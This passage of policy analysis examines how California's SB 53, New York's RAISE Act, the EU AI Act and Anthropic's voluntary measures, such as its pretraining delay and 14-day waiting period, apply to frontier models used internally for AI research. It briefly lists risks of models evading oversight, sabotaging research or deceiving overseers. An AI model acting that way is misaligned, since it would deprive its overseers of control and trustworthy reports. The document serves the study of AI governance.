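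The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves an even larger gap for research automation. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company whose models had tripled the pace of its research would have to assess the speed-up only to the extent that it made such an incident more likely.

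Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a foreign government stole a company's best model, this part of the law might not require the company to tell California.

Companies also file these summaries only every three months. A model that enters internal use the day after a filing could help build its successor before the next summary is due.

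According to Zvi, Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility, and said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* treats the framework as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". If California enforces the framework rather than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, SB 53 doesn't make the policy's promises binding.

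*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, defends the law's basic approach. It argues that governments know too little about AI risks to write good detailed rules, but may suffer serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, the state trusts companies to manage their risks but can check what they say, which is supposed to produce the missing evidence. The report still concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and better incident reports, and will have to respond to AI that fully automates its own development.

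### New York: faster reports and an agreed schedule

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the original text with text from California's law. The two states' duties on internal use are therefore almost identical.

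*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes New York's quarterly summaries as matching California's. But under the text from the New York State Senate, a company that wants a different schedule needs the regulator's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform the state in writing. New York also gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, starting when the company has good reason to believe that one has happened.

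New York goes further in one respect, barring large developers from developing or operating an advanced model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. But the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so it works more like a business registration than a safety licence.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, with revenue just above $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company that used an unreleased model only in California would not have to report on it to New York.

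### Does the EU AI Act reach a model that never goes on sale?

Unlike the two state laws, the EU's AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it covers internal use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats this as an open question and sets out the arguments on both sides.

The Act treats models differently from systems, which combine one or more models with the software and tools that let them act. It applies to a company that places a system on the EU market or "puts it into service" there. For general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, it mentions only placing them on the market. A company could therefore argue that a model it never sells is outside the Act.

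Pistillo's most persuasive reply has three steps:

1. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU.
2. A model needs tools, code and computing power to do research, so in practice the company builds it into a system.
3. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

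The model can then fall under the Act without leaving the company. Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that "placing on the market" includes a provider's use of a model in its own business. The European Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, because they list use for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. But Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between the Act's two terms.

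The argument that the EU AI Act doesn't cover models used only inside companies rests on several exceptions. Recital 97 excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems and models made and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service.

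On Pistillo's reading, the Act applies if an American company builds an unreleased model into a coding agent and its staff in Paris use the agent to write code for a product. It may also apply if only staff in California use the agent, as long as colleagues in Paris use what it produces. But if the company created the agent only to do AI research, it could claim the exemption for scientific research.

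A company could claim that exemption most easily for models that could automate AI research, but it would have to show that research was the model's only purpose. That would be difficult if the model also drafted contracts or was later sold. The company would also struggle to argue that building its next commercial model isn't essential to providing a product. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover internal deployment in general, except for models that meet the scientific research exemption, but that it arguably doesn't cover testing before internal deployment.

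The dispute matters less for a model that a company plans to sell in the EU. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Signatories promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing or using it only if they find the risks acceptable. Unlike either state law, the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risks. Signatories must also report how they use a model to develop or evaluate other models, and how they plan to improve it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

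The outcome of the dispute will determine whether a company has any of these duties for a model it doesn't plan to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's voluntary measures in late 2026 were more specific than anything in these laws. Amodei described them on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that followed his September call for slower AI development.

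Anthropic moved pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes CEO Amodei's explanation that the next generation required better alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

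For this decision, Anthropic assumed that the next model would be more dangerous and asked whether its safeguards were ready, which is close to what METR had recommended in January 2025. Its earlier decisions about Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had depended on showing what a finished model could or couldn't do.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more research into similar environments. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using major new algorithms in training, it was also checking whether they would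 make models less safe or harder to monitor.

Some of this puts into practice the plans in Anthropic's policy, which had promised research into stronger security but not the security itself.

### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety work are exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Two weeks is about as long as METR needs to measure one model's time horizon.

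Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The comparison is apt, because a fixed wait has little effect on slow progress but a large effect on fast progress. If a company can't start on a successor until its newest model is allowed to help, then:

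generations per year = 365 ÷ (days to build a successor + days of waiting)

| Days to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

With a 90-day wait, the company could produce at most about four generations a year, however good its models became at research. With a 14-day wait, the limit would be 26, so Anthropic's version would do little to stop a runaway process. Both waits would slow progress less than the table suggests, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime and the company could make bigger improvements in each generation.

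### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reviews the safety of models before using them internally, and it imposed restrictions after the July incident. Zvi reports that the company has also followed Anthropic in promising to let in embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within a firm with access similar to its employees'. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps across the industry.

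Google's closest equivalent is the safety case review it introduced in September 2025 for large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's September essay, as did Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

Google has shown no public sign of a delay like Anthropic's. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports that the company introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. It also reports that Google's Logan Kilpatrick spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build better versions of itself. Frequent releases make it harder for a competitor to justify waiting, though they don't show how carefully a company uses its unreleased models.

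### What Amodei wants the law to require

Amodei proposed federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a link between the pace of AI progress and progress on safeguards. Companies would have to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. Under the last part, the law could stop a company from training or deploying a model that crosses a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safeguards.

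The power to block internal use would be the largest change from SB 53. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that wants to use a model for research might have to convince a regulator, and not just itself as at present, that the model is incapable of causing serious harm or that its safeguards are good enough.

How much this would change depends on what risk Congress considers unacceptable. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported on a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that Politico had obtained. The draft would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the same figures California uses to define catastrophic risk. Calvin also objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law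 should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

Anthropic has already begun some of what its head proposes. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says the company now assesses risks when it trains and uses models internally, and works with evaluators who have access inside the company.

### Which risks the rules cover

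METR and others had argued in 2025 that internal use creates several separate risks. By December 2026, the law covered these unevenly.

| Risk of internal use | Legal duty | Voluntary measure |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the weights | State laws require a company to describe and follow its own security practices, but set no minimum | Anthropic's restricted clusters |
| Employees or executives misuse the model | State laws cover this only if it could cause a catastrophe of a listed kind | Monitoring of internal use |
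| The model evades oversight or sabotages research | State laws require a company to assess and manage catastrophic risks from this, and to report some cases of deception | Alignment work and embedded evaluators |
| AI research outpaces safety work | State laws have no specific duty. The EU's Code covers research automation, if a company has signed it and the Act reaches the model | Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait |
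| The public doesn't know | State laws require confidential summaries to a regulator | Published risk reports |

The rules and safeguards are weakest against the risk that Anthropic's research threshold is meant to detect. A company can double the pace of its research without telling anyone outside and still comply with both state laws, if it honestly judges that none of the kinds of catastrophe the laws list is a material risk.

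Chan and colleagues similarly find that existing rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for internal research or don't specify what companies should measure. They suggest that companies report the share of research contributions that AI produces, gains in algorithmic efficiency, and how spending is divided between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Companies would also tell governments how they decide to expand a model's internal use and what incidents have occurred. A regulator could use these reports to check a claim of slow progress against several kinds of evidence, instead of relying on a company's account of one model.

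### Cost, secrecy and rivals

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, doubts that the delay harmed Anthropic much. The company released new models on schedule in September and November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

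Its stronger objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Outsiders never saw the original date for pretraining and won't see the new one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. This exemption could be large, since a better way to train or debug models can serve both safety and capabilities work. The best public evidence of the delay is Anthropic's October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. In it, the company told investors that it had put off pretraining by more than a month.

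Embedded evaluators could check the schedule and how Anthropic classifies its research, if they had enough access. Zvi welcomes the promises to admit them but writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them full employee access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He wants stricter rules than Amodei does, and worries that companies could game risk reports and that audits would have no consequences.

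Other critics fear that the rules would be too strong. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also argues that established companies can afford the lawyers that new rules require, and would end up writing the rules to keep others out. State laws apply most duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which reduces the burden on small companies but doesn't stop the largest ones from influencing what those duties are.

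President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China could catch up, according to InfoCom. Amodei replies that tighter export controls on chips would preserve the American lead, which he puts at 6 to 12 months at most, and give companies time to be careful. Two 90-day waits would use up about six months of that lead if companies made no progress while waiting and Chinese developers didn't slow down. The real loss would be smaller, since other research could continue, but a series of long waits would be much harder to defend against the objection about China than Anthropic's single six-week delay.
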